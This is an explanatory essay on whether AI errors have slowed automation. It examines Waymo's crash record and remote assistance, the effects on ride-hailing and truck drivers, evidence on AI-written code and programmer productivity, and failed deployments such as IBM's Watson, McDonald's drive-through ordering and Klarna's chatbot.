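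Whether Waymo's cars look safer than human drivers can depend on the human baseline. Waymo has one injury crash per 1.5 million miles. On the streets where it operates, counted in Waymo's way, people have one about every 265,000 miles. Waymo would look slightly worse than people against Shladover's national figure of one injury crash per 64,000 hours, which is about one per 1.9 million miles if the average speed is 30 miles an hour. But that figure includes freeways, omits unreported crashes, and counts a crash between two cars once instead of once for each car.

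Waymo has an interest in the result, so outside checks are valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, reviewed the crash reports that companies sent to the federal government between 2021 and 2024 and kept only the crashes that an ordinary person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that, over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

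The institute found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles. The San Francisco figure is far below the 90% reduction in Waymo's table, but the two studies don't contradict each other because they cover different years and different kinds of crash.

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) collects the main objections. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, says the comparison is unfair because most of Waymo's driving was on streets with limits of 35 miles an hour or less. This is a good reason not to apply the results to freeways, but Waymo had already excluded freeways from the human figures. Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University notes that about half of Waymo's miles in California are driven with no passengers, so there are fewer people in the car to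 hurt. That must explain some of the fall in injuries, but not why crashes that set off an airbag in any of the vehicles also fell by 82%, or why injury crashes involving pedestrians fell by 93%.

Koopman's stronger objection is that Waymo updates its software often, so the record of older versions may not describe the current one. In December 2025 the company issued a recall because its cars kept driving past stopped school buses. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, suggested that a faulty update was to blame. A single update can introduce the same fault into every car in a fleet at once, which is very unlikely to happen with a taxi firm's human drivers.

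Deaths are the hardest outcome to compare. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, points out that Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in their first 127 million miles, although they were not directly responsible for either. That is one fatal crash per 64 million miles, compared with one death per 80 million miles for American drivers. Two crashes are far too few to draw a conclusion from, because they are consistent with a true rate anywhere between one per 18 million miles and one per 520 million. The comparison also divides a crash between a Waymo and another car by Waymo's miles alone, while the national figure divides it by the miles of both vehicles. Koopman thinks a clear answer needs about two billion miles, and Waymo agrees that it has driven too few so far.

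The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies to Zipper that sceptics ignore how large the differences are. By many measures of danger, Waymo does 80% to 90% better than human drivers. The reply is right about injuries on city streets, where no plausible correction would remove a gap that large, but it doesn't settle the question about deaths.

Neither side compares Waymo with the professional drivers it replaces. The human figures include teenagers and people driving drunk or exhausted, and a professional taxi driver is probably safer than that average. Waymo says that nobody publishes the crash and mileage data needed to measure taxi and ride-hailing drivers separately. It has used insurance claims over 25 million miles to make a tougher comparison, with people driving recent car models, which have better safety equipment. Waymo's cars still had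 90% fewer injury claims.

### How the cars got round the rare cases

Waymo's software still does strange things. Its cars have driven into flood water and through a scene where police had their guns drawn. Liu says that in about 95% of cases where a driverless car crashes or can't continue, a person would have found the situation routine.

Brooks faced one of these situations outside his house in November 2025. A delivery truck had stopped on his steep, narrow street with a nine-foot load sticking out at the back, and an empty Waymo tried to squeeze past. He was afraid the car would hit the delivery driver, so he walked towards it until it backed away. It tried twice more, then waited, turned round and left. Brooks assumes a remote worker gave it directions.

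Waymo reduced the number of rare events its cars faced by choosing where to drive. Its cars use streets the company has mapped in advance, and its first five cities get almost no snow. Cruise, the driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, used to stop its service in San Francisco at any sign of fog. Denver gets heavy snow most winters, so Waymo's expansion there tests its cars in conditions its crash record does not yet cover.

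Low speeds also help because a car that doesn't understand what it sees on a city street can usually stop, which causes a delay but may prevent a crash. On a freeway, stopping is itself dangerous. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an SUV that tried to drive around a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeway crashes like this one.

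Once the car has stopped, a remote worker can help it get moving again by looking at its camera feeds and answering a question from the software or suggesting a path. The software therefore no longer has to solve every rare case, but it does have to recognise when it is in one, because it won't request help if it misreads the situation with high confidence.

A Cruise self-driving taxi handled one such rare event badly. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed under the taxi. A person would probably have stayed put, but the taxi pulled over to the kerb, dragging the pedestrian 20 feet. California regulators fined Cruise after concluding that it had not been fully truthful about the crash, and the pedestrian received a settlement of about $10 million. General Motors suspended the service in 2023 and closed it in December 2024.

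This is the closest case in the driving record to what the pessimists described, because a rare event that no one had prepared for ended a service. But the company's lack of candour was also a major reason the service ended, and Waymo kept operating in the same city.

Brooks wrote that people believed the cars needed help "every few miles". California's regulator has since published figures, in which Hubbard finds 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter of 2026, or about one every 200 miles. Part of the difference may be that a car can request help without stopping.

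Even at a generous ten minutes per stop, remote workers would have spent about 27,000 hours helping the cars that quarter. The cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in that time, which is 2.2 million hours at an average of 15 miles an hour, so one hour of help would cover about 80 hours of driving. Waymo also needs people for work that a taxi driver does without a separate payment. They clean and charge the cars, and the company pays gig workers around $20 a time for jobs such as shutting a door that a passenger left open.

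### The night the traffic lights failed

On 20 December 2025, a power cut spread across much of San Francisco. Drivers must by law treat a dark traffic light as a stop sign, and Waymo's software does the same, but sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote worker before proceeding. Waymo's cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and sent so many requests at once that the workers fell behind. Stationary cars blocked busy intersections until the company suspended the service and instructed them to park.

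A single dark traffic light is an easy problem. The cars had trouble because they all met dark lights at the same time, and a company with enough remote staff for an average day will not have enough when that happens. At the California rate, 1,000 cars averaging 15 miles an hour would normally stop for help about 75 times an hour. If each stop took three minutes, four people could handle them all. If a power cut made every car ask for help once every ten minutes, the company would need 300 people. Human drivers also meet dark traffic lights at the same time, but each driver can decide what to do without remote help.

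Forecasters who worried about rare events mostly imagined a strange object in front of one car. Rare events that affect a whole city, such as power cuts and earthquakes, may be a bigger problem for a fleet. An earthquake could also bring down the phone network that connects the cars to their remote helpers.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can go ahead with fewer confirmations. It had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when the fleet was small. Reducing them saves labour, but the cars must then be right more often without help. The company also said that it would train more firefighters and police to deal with its cars, beyond the 25,000 it had already trained. Brooks objects that this gives extra work to people who will already be busy in a disaster. They would be doing part of Waymo's checking at public expense.

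### Is this what people meant by self-driving?

Brooks argues that companies have quietly dropped the goal of a car that needs no human help. Even level four on the SAE scale means that no person will have to take over, so he considers a car that calls for help to fall somewhat short of level four, even if it looks driverless to onlookers. Cummings similarly complains that safety claims mean little without information about "the nature of human babysitting".

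Waymo replies that remote workers only give the car information, that the car does the driving, and that an outside auditor has confirmed this is autonomous by industry standards. The insurance institute also classes Waymo's cars as level four. Zipper, however, describes the remote staff as backup drivers who sometimes take the controls. Companies publish too little for outsiders to tell exactly when remote staff are advising the car and when they are driving it.

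Brooks is right about the original promise, since nobody can buy a car that will take them anywhere while they sleep. Private buyers can get level two systems, which require the driver to stay alert. His main practical point is also reasonable, because paying remote staff makes it harder for driverless taxis to undercut ordinary ones.

But this distinction is of little use to a taxi driver who wants to know whether the job is secure. When a passenger takes a Waymo across San Francisco, no driver earns the fare, even if someone in a call centre spent two minutes on the trip.

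### What happened to drivers

People who drive for a living still far outnumber robotaxis. Uber paid about 8.8 million drivers worldwide in the second quarter of 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review, though many of them work only a few hours a week. A driver who completes two trips an hour for 40 hours a week provides 80 rides, so Waymo's 500,000 weekly rides equal the work of roughly 6,000 full-time drivers. Even if every one of those rides had come from a human driver, the loss would hardly be visible in national employment figures.

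Some Waymo rides are probably additional trips rather than replacements for Uber trips. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) compared Uber customers who started using Waymo with others in the same cities. Uber trips fell at nearly the same rate in both groups, while the Waymo users took more rides in total. The comparison included only 268 Waymo users, all early adopters and unusually heavy users, so it is weak evidence of what happens when everybody has the app.

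Truck drivers far outnumber taxi drivers in official statistics, with about 2.2 million people driving heavy trucks in the United States in 2024. The technology company Aurora began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer. Driving only between two depots restricts the scope of the task, but a loaded truck at freeway speed can't rely on stopping in uncertain situations. The forecast that truck drivers would be obsolete by 2019 was badly wrong, and AI errors are a large part of the reason.

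Taxi drivers' jobs have other protections. GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025) quotes Leah Kaplan, who studies the subject, on how easily people forget what drivers provided besides driving. A driver can lift a suitcase or help a frail passenger to the door. Waymo has also been short of cars. One estimate put its fleet at about 1,800 in August 2025, and Brooks still found the wait longer than for an Uber at most times of day. In the cities where Waymo operates, its small fleet probably now protects more driving jobs than its software's crash rate does.

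In Atlanta, where robotaxis are common, the rideshare drivers' union reports lower pay and longer waits between rides since Waymo arrived in June 2025. The union has proposed a fee of 50 cents to $1 on each robotaxi ride to help pay for retraining, according to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026).

The best figures come from Gridwise, which tracks ride-hailing drivers' earnings. Hourly pay fell by 4.7% in Los Angeles and 6.9% in San Francisco between July 2024 and July 2025, according to The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay*. Quartz reports that in late 2025, drivers in five robotaxi cities completed 5.3% fewer trips an hour than a year earlier, compared with a 2.6% fall nationally. About half of the decline in those cities therefore had no obvious link to robotaxis.

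Gridwise's later report, *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*, covers the two years to mid-2026 and finds less uniformly bad results for drivers. San Francisco drivers earned 16% more per quarter at the end of the period than at the start. The typical passenger still paid $16.95 a trip, but platforms such as Uber and Lyft cut their fee from $3.10 to $1.64. Competition from Waymo may have forced them to give up some profit to keep both passengers and drivers. Gridwise warns that it can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in each city. Average earnings can also rise because part-time drivers quit and leave more rides for the rest.

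Drivers in Los Angeles did worse. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, October 2026) reported that, according to Gridwise data, they have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. The share of each fare that the platforms kept fell by 46% in San Francisco over the two years but by only 3.3% in Los Angeles, which did little to offset the rides that Los Angeles drivers lost.

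## Did faulty code keep programmers in work?

At some companies AI went from writing almost none of the code to writing most of it in under two years. Sceptics had expected bugs to prevent this, for much the same reasons that others expected mistranslations to block automated translation and rare events on the road to block driverless cars. Unlike a driver, who can't take back a bad turn, a programmer can run a faulty program, watch it fail and fix it before anyone else uses it.

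### Forecasts about buggy code

In January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Matt Welsh, a former Harvard professor who ran an AI software company, published an essay titled "The End of Programming". Slashdot's *AI-Powered Software Delivery Company Predicts 'The End of Programming'* quotes his prediction that "Programming will be obsolete", because trained AI systems would replace most human-written programs. He expected this to happen in about three years, according to The New Stack's *Coding Sucks Anyway* (2023).

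The three years ended in February 2026, and programmers still had jobs. Welsh also seems to have been wrong about how the change would happen, since AI has mostly written conventional programs instead of replacing them.

People had good reason to doubt him at the time. In December 2022 Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, banned answers generated by ChatGPT because "the average rate of getting correct answers from ChatGPT is too low". The wrong answers often looked plausible, so a volunteer who knew the subject had to read each one closely, which took much longer than the seconds needed to generate it. Stack Overflow was judging ChatGPT as it was then, and made no forecast about jobs.

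*AI for software engineering* (Meyer, 2025) gave a much fuller argument that errors would keep programmers necessary. Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, had already published a blog post titled *AI does not help programmers* in 2023. He accepts that AI has transformed translation and the reading of medical images, where a machine is useful if it is wrong less often than the alternative. He argues that software is different because there are essentially only two kinds of program, "a program that works; and a useless program". A language model produces the most likely answer, which may not be correct, and he doubts that better models will fix this.

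Meyer is especially worried about what he calls hallucination loops. In an experiment he helped run, programmers tried to repair faulty programs with help from a language model. The model sometimes gave advice that was wrong but convincing. The programmers followed it, saw that the program still didn't quite work, asked for another improvement, and usually gave up after a few rounds.

Meyer also argues that errors compound, as the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra did in 1970. A system of 1,000 modules, each 99.9% likely to be correct, has only a 37% chance of being correct as a whole. But Dijkstra was discussing programs written by people, who went on to build far larger systems by testing the modules and repairing the faulty ones. The loops are the stronger part of Meyer's case because they give a reason to think that a machine's faults are harder to find.

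Meyer's forecast covers business software and systems whose failure could cause a catastrophe. He set no date, and he exempted casual software, such as a small website or a demonstration for investors, which he thought AI could already produce without a programmer.

Kang and Shaw (2024), in *tl;dr*, also expected software engineers to stay in work, but mostly for reasons other than bugs. They cite a National Academies study which found that bugs caused only 3% of software accidents. The rest came from misunderstood requirements and designs that people found hard to use, and a program can have these problems even when it matches its specification. In 1993, for example, a Lufthansa plane overran a runway and two people died. Its software was written on the assumption that the wheels of a plane on the ground would be turning above a certain speed, but on the wet runway they were sliding.

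Kang and Shaw infer that engineers will still have to work out what a program should do, using knowledge that often exists only in somebody's head. They think this work is unlikely ever to be completely automated. That could be true even if far fewer people did the work, and the same applies to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' similar statement about translators.

Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025, in the interview where he described the "march of nines", that coding agents had been little help with his latest project because they kept misunderstanding code written in an unusual way. He expected it to take about a decade before agents could work like employees. In January 2026 he wrote that he had since gone, in a few weeks, from doing about 80% of his coding by hand, with autocomplete, to leaving about 80% of it to agents. He still found mistakes, which he compared to those of a hasty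 junior programmer, but he no longer thought they were a reason to write the code himself. The decade isn't over, and his change of practice doesn't refute his forecast, because he was still supervising the agents.

### "AI is writing 90 percent of the code"

On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that in three to six months AI would be writing "90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months it might be writing "essentially all" of it.

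Amodei's forecast was about who writes the code. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said programmers would still have to specify what the program is for, make the main design decisions, fit the new code to other people's, and judge whether the design is secure. He expected AI to make programmers more productive while it remained bad at these tasks, but thought it would eventually take over the tasks too. Fortune (2025) nevertheless wrote that his prediction "could kill thousands of jobs in software development".

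The first deadline passed in September 2025. If "the code" means all code everywhere, Amodei was clearly wrong. The following January, Fortune (2026) put AI's share at about 20% to 40% in most businesses. A more generous reading is that he meant code at Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* judged the forecast by that reading seven months after he made it, and still doubted that it had come true.

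It is harder to tell when Anthropic reached 90%. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who created the company's coding tool, Claude Code, wrote that AI was producing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Fortune (2026). But Anthropic's report *When AI builds itself* gave a figure of only "more than 80%" for May, so Cherny's estimate was probably too high or left out part of the company's work. In October Anthropic stated in its filing to sell shares to the public that its AI model, Claude, had written over 90% of code contributions in September. On the generous reading, the forecast probably came true between May and September 2026, after 14 to 18 months instead of three to six.

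Amodei's forecast missed, although The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's share was in the low single digits in February 2025, a month before he spoke. Anyone who had expected bugs to keep AI's share below half for the rest of the decade would have been much further off.

| Whose code | Period | Share written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, merged code | February 2025 | Low single digits |
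| Programmers and managers in a survey | 2025 | 42%, including code that AI "significantly assisted" |
| Google, new code | Autumn 2025 | 50% |
| Google, new code | April 2026 | 75% |
| Anthropic, merged code | May 2026 | Over 80% |
| Anthropic, code contributions | September 2026 | Over 90% |

The Google figures and the survey, by the software company Sonar, come from EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Google counts code that AI generated and an engineer approved, while Sonar asked 1,149 people to estimate their own use of AI or their team's. Neither gives the share of code written by AI across the whole industry. In early 2026 Claude Code wrote about 4% of changes on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, but that figure covers only one of several popular tools.

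Anthropic's latest figure is also vague. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, points out that the company doesn't define a "contribution", which could be one line or a large set of changes. The company also doesn't disclose how much of Claude's code it deployed without human edits.

The definition matters more because, according to the filing, the average Anthropic engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If people had still written 10% of that, each engineer would have been writing four and a half times as much code by hand as in 2024, even though engineers were supposedly giving up writing by hand. Either Claude's share of the lines is well above 90%, or the two figures count different things.

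Writing more code doesn't necessarily produce more useful software. Anthropic had reported an eightfold increase in code for its typical engineer in the second quarter, but HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* notes that the company admitted lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain. Fraga (2026), in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*, reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, no longer considers AI's share of code a useful measure. Google now tracks productivity and quality.

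Amodei made a bolder forecast in January 2026, when he said that AI might be doing most or all of software engineers' work within six to twelve months. That period ends in a few weeks, and Anthropic still describes its engineers as directing and reviewing Claude's work. The company may keep people in charge of some of that work for reasons unrelated to bugs. According to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), it does not expect to be able to let Claude build its own successors safely without real human oversight, even if this becomes technically possible.

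### Slower with AI, then probably faster

A programmer gains from a tool that makes mistakes only if finding and fixing them takes less time than the tool saves. In early 2025, METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measured this in an experiment with 16 programmers who contribute to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). On average, the projects had over a million lines of code, and the programmers had worked on them for five years.

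Each programmer listed real tasks that needed doing and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then chose at random whether the programmer could use AI for each task. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and versions of Claude that were among the best models then available. The programmers recorded their screens as they completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

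The tasks took 19% longer when the programmers were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the experiment they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The researchers also asked economists and machine learning experts to predict the result, and their average forecasts were reductions of 39% and 38%, respectively.

The AI's errors were part of the reason. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Checking and cleaning took 9% of their working time. But Becker and colleagues found four other likely causes: the programmers already knew the code extremely well, the projects were huge, much of the relevant knowledge was unwritten, and over-optimism led them to use AI when it didn't help.

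The sceptics were right about this kind of work in early 2025, but the human baseline was unusually strong, and other settings gave different results. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers a complex task and found that AI cut the time by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. Google chose the task, so the engineers lacked the advantage of picking their own work from a project they knew well.

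METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with better AI tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones.

| | First experiment | Second, returning programmers | Second, new programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Time with AI allowed | 19% longer | 18% shorter | 4% shorter |
| Range allowing for chance | 2% to 39% longer | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

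The later figures suggest that AI had begun to save time, but neither rules out the possibility that it had no effect. METR considers them unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another finished none of the tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI.

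METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to decline. Some people now ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, so they could not say how long a single task had taken.

If programmers leave out the tasks where AI helps most, the experiment will understate AI's benefit. METR therefore treats the second set of results as probably a lower limit. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), starts from an overall time saving of about 6% and finds that the saving ranged from 5% to 25% in different circumstances. Under assumptions deliberately favourable to AI, its estimate rises to about 20%.

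The first experiment may have had a milder version of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back important or daunting tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. The participant could believe that AI had slowed them down at the time, but warned that it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later, and people went on citing it for much longer.

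Programmers turned down $50 an hour to avoid working without AI, but this doesn't prove that it helps them much. The first group believed that AI was helping while it slowed them down. Some of them found it less tiring to use, which is a good reason to want it but not evidence of speed. In May METR (2026) tried a survey instead, which asked separately how much faster people worked and how much more valuable their output was. It warned that people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

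### Why mistakes in code cost less

Many of the mistakes that sceptics worried about are easy to catch. Most programmers use a compiler or a similar tool, which translates a program into instructions for the machine and rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. In many languages it also rejects calls to functions that don't exist, so if an AI invents a function, the programmer usually gets an error message. Programmers also write automated tests, which run the program on examples with known answers and can replace an hour of careful reading with a few seconds of computer time.

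AI gained much more from these checks once it could use them itself. When an assistant only suggests code, the engineer has to paste it in, run it and pass on the error message, whereas an agent can run the code, read the message and try again. According to skybrian-links' summary of *When AI builds itself*, the amount of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code, and climbed faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. The models also improved over this period, so the checks can't explain the whole increase.

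If tests catch nine in ten of the faulty modules in Meyer's 1,000-module system, and a person or program fixes them, the chance that the whole system is correct rises from 37% to about 90%. This helps explain why the same models could be useful to programmers before they were useful in jobs where only an expert can tell whether the answer is right.

Coding mistakes that get through can often be reversed, unlike a taxi crash. Programmers keep every earlier version of their code, so they can restore yesterday's program if today's fails. A company can also release a change to 1% of its customers and watch for complaints. A fault that would have cost $100,000 if it affected every customer might then cost about $1,000 before the company withdraws it.

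As AI took over writing and testing code, engineers moved to giving instructions and reviewing the results. Cherny wrote that he had not edited code by hand for more than two months. He had submitted 27 sets of changes one day and 22 the next, all written by Claude. If he worked eight hours on the busier day, he had about 18 minutes for each set, so he can't have spent long reading any of them and must have relied heavily on tests or other AI systems to review the code. Anthropic's filing includes code review among the jobs Claude now does.

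Much of this is the professional software that Meyer expected to need programmers. Google's figure and Anthropic's 80% are both for production code, meaning code that their products use. Meyer was too pessimistic about how much of that code AI could write, but he was right that companies would still need engineers to decide what to build and whether to trust it. He also estimated that coding was only 10% to 20% of the cost of a professional project, so if AI made the coding free and changed nothing else, a company would save at most a fifth.

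### Faults that pass the tests

Security flaws are the clearest example of errors that ordinary tests miss. A web shop's search box may work for every customer and still let an attacker download everyone's address by typing a database command into it. Ordinary tests check that the program does what it should, so the shop's owner learns of the flaw only if somebody looks for it. In 2025 the security company Veracode found that AI-generated code passed its security checks only 55% of the time, according to *AI Coding Writes 75% of Google Code but Fails Security* (Blake, 2026).

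That is a poor result, but it doesn't by itself show that AI is worse than a programmer. People write insecure code too, and a fair comparison would put their code through the same checks. Companies can also run such checks automatically and have an agent fix any flaws found. The remaining danger is vulnerabilities that the tools can't detect and the reviewers don't know how to look for.

Tests are also limited by the understanding of the person or machine that writes them. If an agent misreads an instruction to charge customers monthly as one to charge them every four weeks, it may write tests that expect 13 payments a year, and the program will pass them all. A person has to notice that the tests are wrong, which is harder when the rest of the program works well.

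Restoring an old version of a program doesn't undo what the new one did while it was running. It won't bring back deleted records that nobody copied, recall leaked medical files or recover a payment that has reached a thief. In aircraft or medical devices, a fault can kill someone before any engineer sees it. Meyer's argument is still strong for such systems. His remedy is to write down in mathematical form exactly what the program must do, then have another program prove that the code does it. AI could help with both steps, but a proof doesn't protect against a wrong specification, like the one behind the Lufthansa accident.

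The amount of code may become a problem too. If an engineer wrote 100 lines a day in 2024, at 45 times that rate they would be responsible for 4,500 lines a day, which would take nine hours to read at 500 lines an hour. Either the company hires more reviewers, or people stop reading most of the code. Companies appear to be choosing the second, which may be reasonable for an internal website. But an engineer who has never read the code will find it hard to step in when the agents can't fix a fault. Meyer mentions a class at MIT in which students used a language model to produce impressive programs that they could neither explain nor change.

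### Fewer young developers

If programmers are moving from writing code to directing and reviewing it, the jobs of the least experienced are most at risk. They are good at small, well-defined tasks, which are also the easiest to hand to an agent, and they are less able to judge whether a design will cause trouble later.

The best-known evidence is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University studied records from ADP, which handles pay for millions of American workers. By July 2025 the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while employment of older developers was stable or growing. The researchers suggest that AI can replace knowledge learned from books more easily than knowledge gained from experience, which fits Kang and Shaw's point about what engineers carry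 in their heads.

The timing doesn't fit this explanation well. The decline began soon after Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT for being wrong too often, and continued through the months when METR found AI slowing experienced programmers down. Errors may have mattered less in beginners' work, where a senior colleague would check the result anyway. Employers may also have stopped hiring because they expected AI to improve. But something else could have caused much of the decline.

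Interest rates are the main rival explanation. The US central bank raised its rate from near zero in March 2022 to over 5% by July 2023, and technology companies that had relied on cheap borrowing cut back. Many had also overhired during the pandemic. From 2022, US tax law made companies spread the cost of developing software over several years instead of deducting it at once, which made developers more expensive to employ. Advertisements for software developers on the job site Indeed peaked in early 2022 and were already falling when ChatGPT came out that November, so AI can't have caused the start of the fall. By mid-2025, the number of advertisements was about a third below its pre-pandemic level.

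Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to separate the two causes by comparing workers within the same company, since a rise in interest rates affects the whole firm. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI still fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. The pattern was similar when they left out technology companies. This makes it unlikely that interest rates explain everything, but doesn't rule it out, because a company short of money may cancel its graduate programme in software before making other cuts.

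Official forecasts for the occupation as a whole were still optimistic. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that jobs for software developers and testers would grow by 15% from 2024 to 2034, while jobs for computer programmers, a much smaller group who mostly write code to other people's designs, would fall by 6%. The bureau's earlier forecasts for translators are a reason for caution about the exact numbers, but the difference between the two groups is plausible. AI's mistakes gave experienced engineers more to review. They did much less to protect the jobs of people who wrote code for those engineers to review, because an agent could write it instead and the same engineers would check its work.

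## When have such forecasts held up?

Some companies have given work to AI and then handed part of it back to people. These reversals are good evidence for the reliability argument because the employers had already decided to automate, so they were not held back by habit or doubt.

### Watson's cancer advice

Expectations were high when IBM's Watson, a computer system that had beaten human champions at the quiz show Jeopardy, moved into health care. Mind Matters' *Failed Prophecies of the Big “AI Takeover” Come at a Cost* quotes Funk and Smith on a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that nurses would become 30% to 50% more productive and rich countries would save up to 2% of their national income.

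MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million on a version of Watson that would recommend treatments. According to Best Practice AI, the project switched from one type of leukaemia to another and then to lung cancer, and never reached its planned trials at two other hospitals. Engadget's *Watson-based cancer project paused after running aground* (2017) reports that the hospital put the project on hold after an audit criticised the spending and the lack of focus. Goldberg and Ong's *Audit* describes how the hospital had also sidestepped its university's purchasing rules. So bad management contributed to this failure, and may have been enough to cause it on its own.

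IBM defended the system by saying it agreed with experts 90% of the time. That would not have saved a specialist much work. If the system disagrees with experts about one patient in ten and gives no sign of which one, the doctor still has to think through all ten cases.

The evidence of errors is stronger for a second product, Watson for Oncology, which IBM developed with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients* summarises internal IBM documents that the medical news site STAT obtained in 2018. IBM's specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". The developers had trained the system on invented patients instead of real ones. According to Fortune (2018), no patients were harmed, and IBM called the report inaccurate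 and out of date and said 230 hospitals used its cancer and genetics products.

Watson only advised oncologists and never replaced them, so no hospital had to rehire any. Its errors meant that doctors could not rely on its advice. AI later succeeded at narrower tasks in cancer care, such as scoring mammograms in Sweden.

### Nine sweet teas

In 2021 McDonald's began testing an IBM system that took drive-through orders by voice. The company hoped to simplify the crew's work and speed up service, according to CBS News' *McDonald's ends AI drive-thru orders*, but some customers found that the system got even simple orders wrong. PYMNTS's *McDonald’s Fired Its AI. Now It’s Back With Google’s* (2026) describes videos in which the system added nine sweet teas to one order and butter to an order of ice cream. McDonald's removed the system from more than 100 restaurants in 2024.

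Such cheap mistakes could end the trial because the machine saved so little labour on each order. If an order takes one minute and the worker earns $15 an hour, the machine saves 25 cents. If a wrong order costs the restaurant $5 in wasted food and time, the machine loses money once its error rate is more than five percentage points above the worker's. A 250-word page of translation at 10 cents a word costs $25, so a machine could add four $5 mistakes to every page and still be cheaper. This may be why translators lost work to software that often made mistakes, while order-takers did not.

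McDonald's stayed away from AI ordering for about two years. In June 2026 it was testing a Google-powered system called ArchIQ at five US restaurants, and ABC News' *McDonald's testing new AI ordering technology at some drive-thrus* (2026) quotes a franchise owner who said 90% of orders needed no human help. By September the company had decided to install the system in all its restaurants, starting in the United States in 2027. It expects to free at least 50 hours of labour a week at each restaurant, slightly more than one full-time job, according to PYMNTS's *McDonald’s Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026).

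The 90% figure is hard to interpret as a measure of accuracy, because orders with unnoticed mistakes also count as needing no help. Popeyes in Britain had already reported 97% accuracy in its own trial in 2024, the year McDonald's ended its test, according to ABC News' *McDonald's is ending its test run of AI-powered drive-thrus with IBM*. A fair comparison would also need the crew's error rate.

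ArchIQ has cheap ways of catching mistakes, though. Customers check the finished order on a screen before they drive forward, at no cost to the restaurant, and the system weighs the bags before they leave the window. The crew can take over difficult orders. At another chain, Checkers & Rally's, AI now takes 1.1 million orders a month, and the number that need a crew member has halved since January, according to PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026).

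### Two call centres

The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in February 2024 that its chatbot was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service staff (Hogg, 2024). In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had thought too much about cost and that the result was "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). An analyst at the research firm Forrester told Customer Experience Dive that customers had complained the chatbot gave generic answers and could not deal with complicated questions.

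Klarna froze hiring but laid nobody off, according to a correction Fortune published to Marcus's article. He had made part of a common mistake, since people often say that Klarna fired its staff, regretted it and hired them back. The 700 mostly measured work that outside contractors had been doing, and Siemiatkowski says those contractors' employees moved on to other clients. Klarna did reverse its reliance on the chatbot. It began recruiting freelance agents, some of them its own customers, who choose when to work as Uber drivers do.

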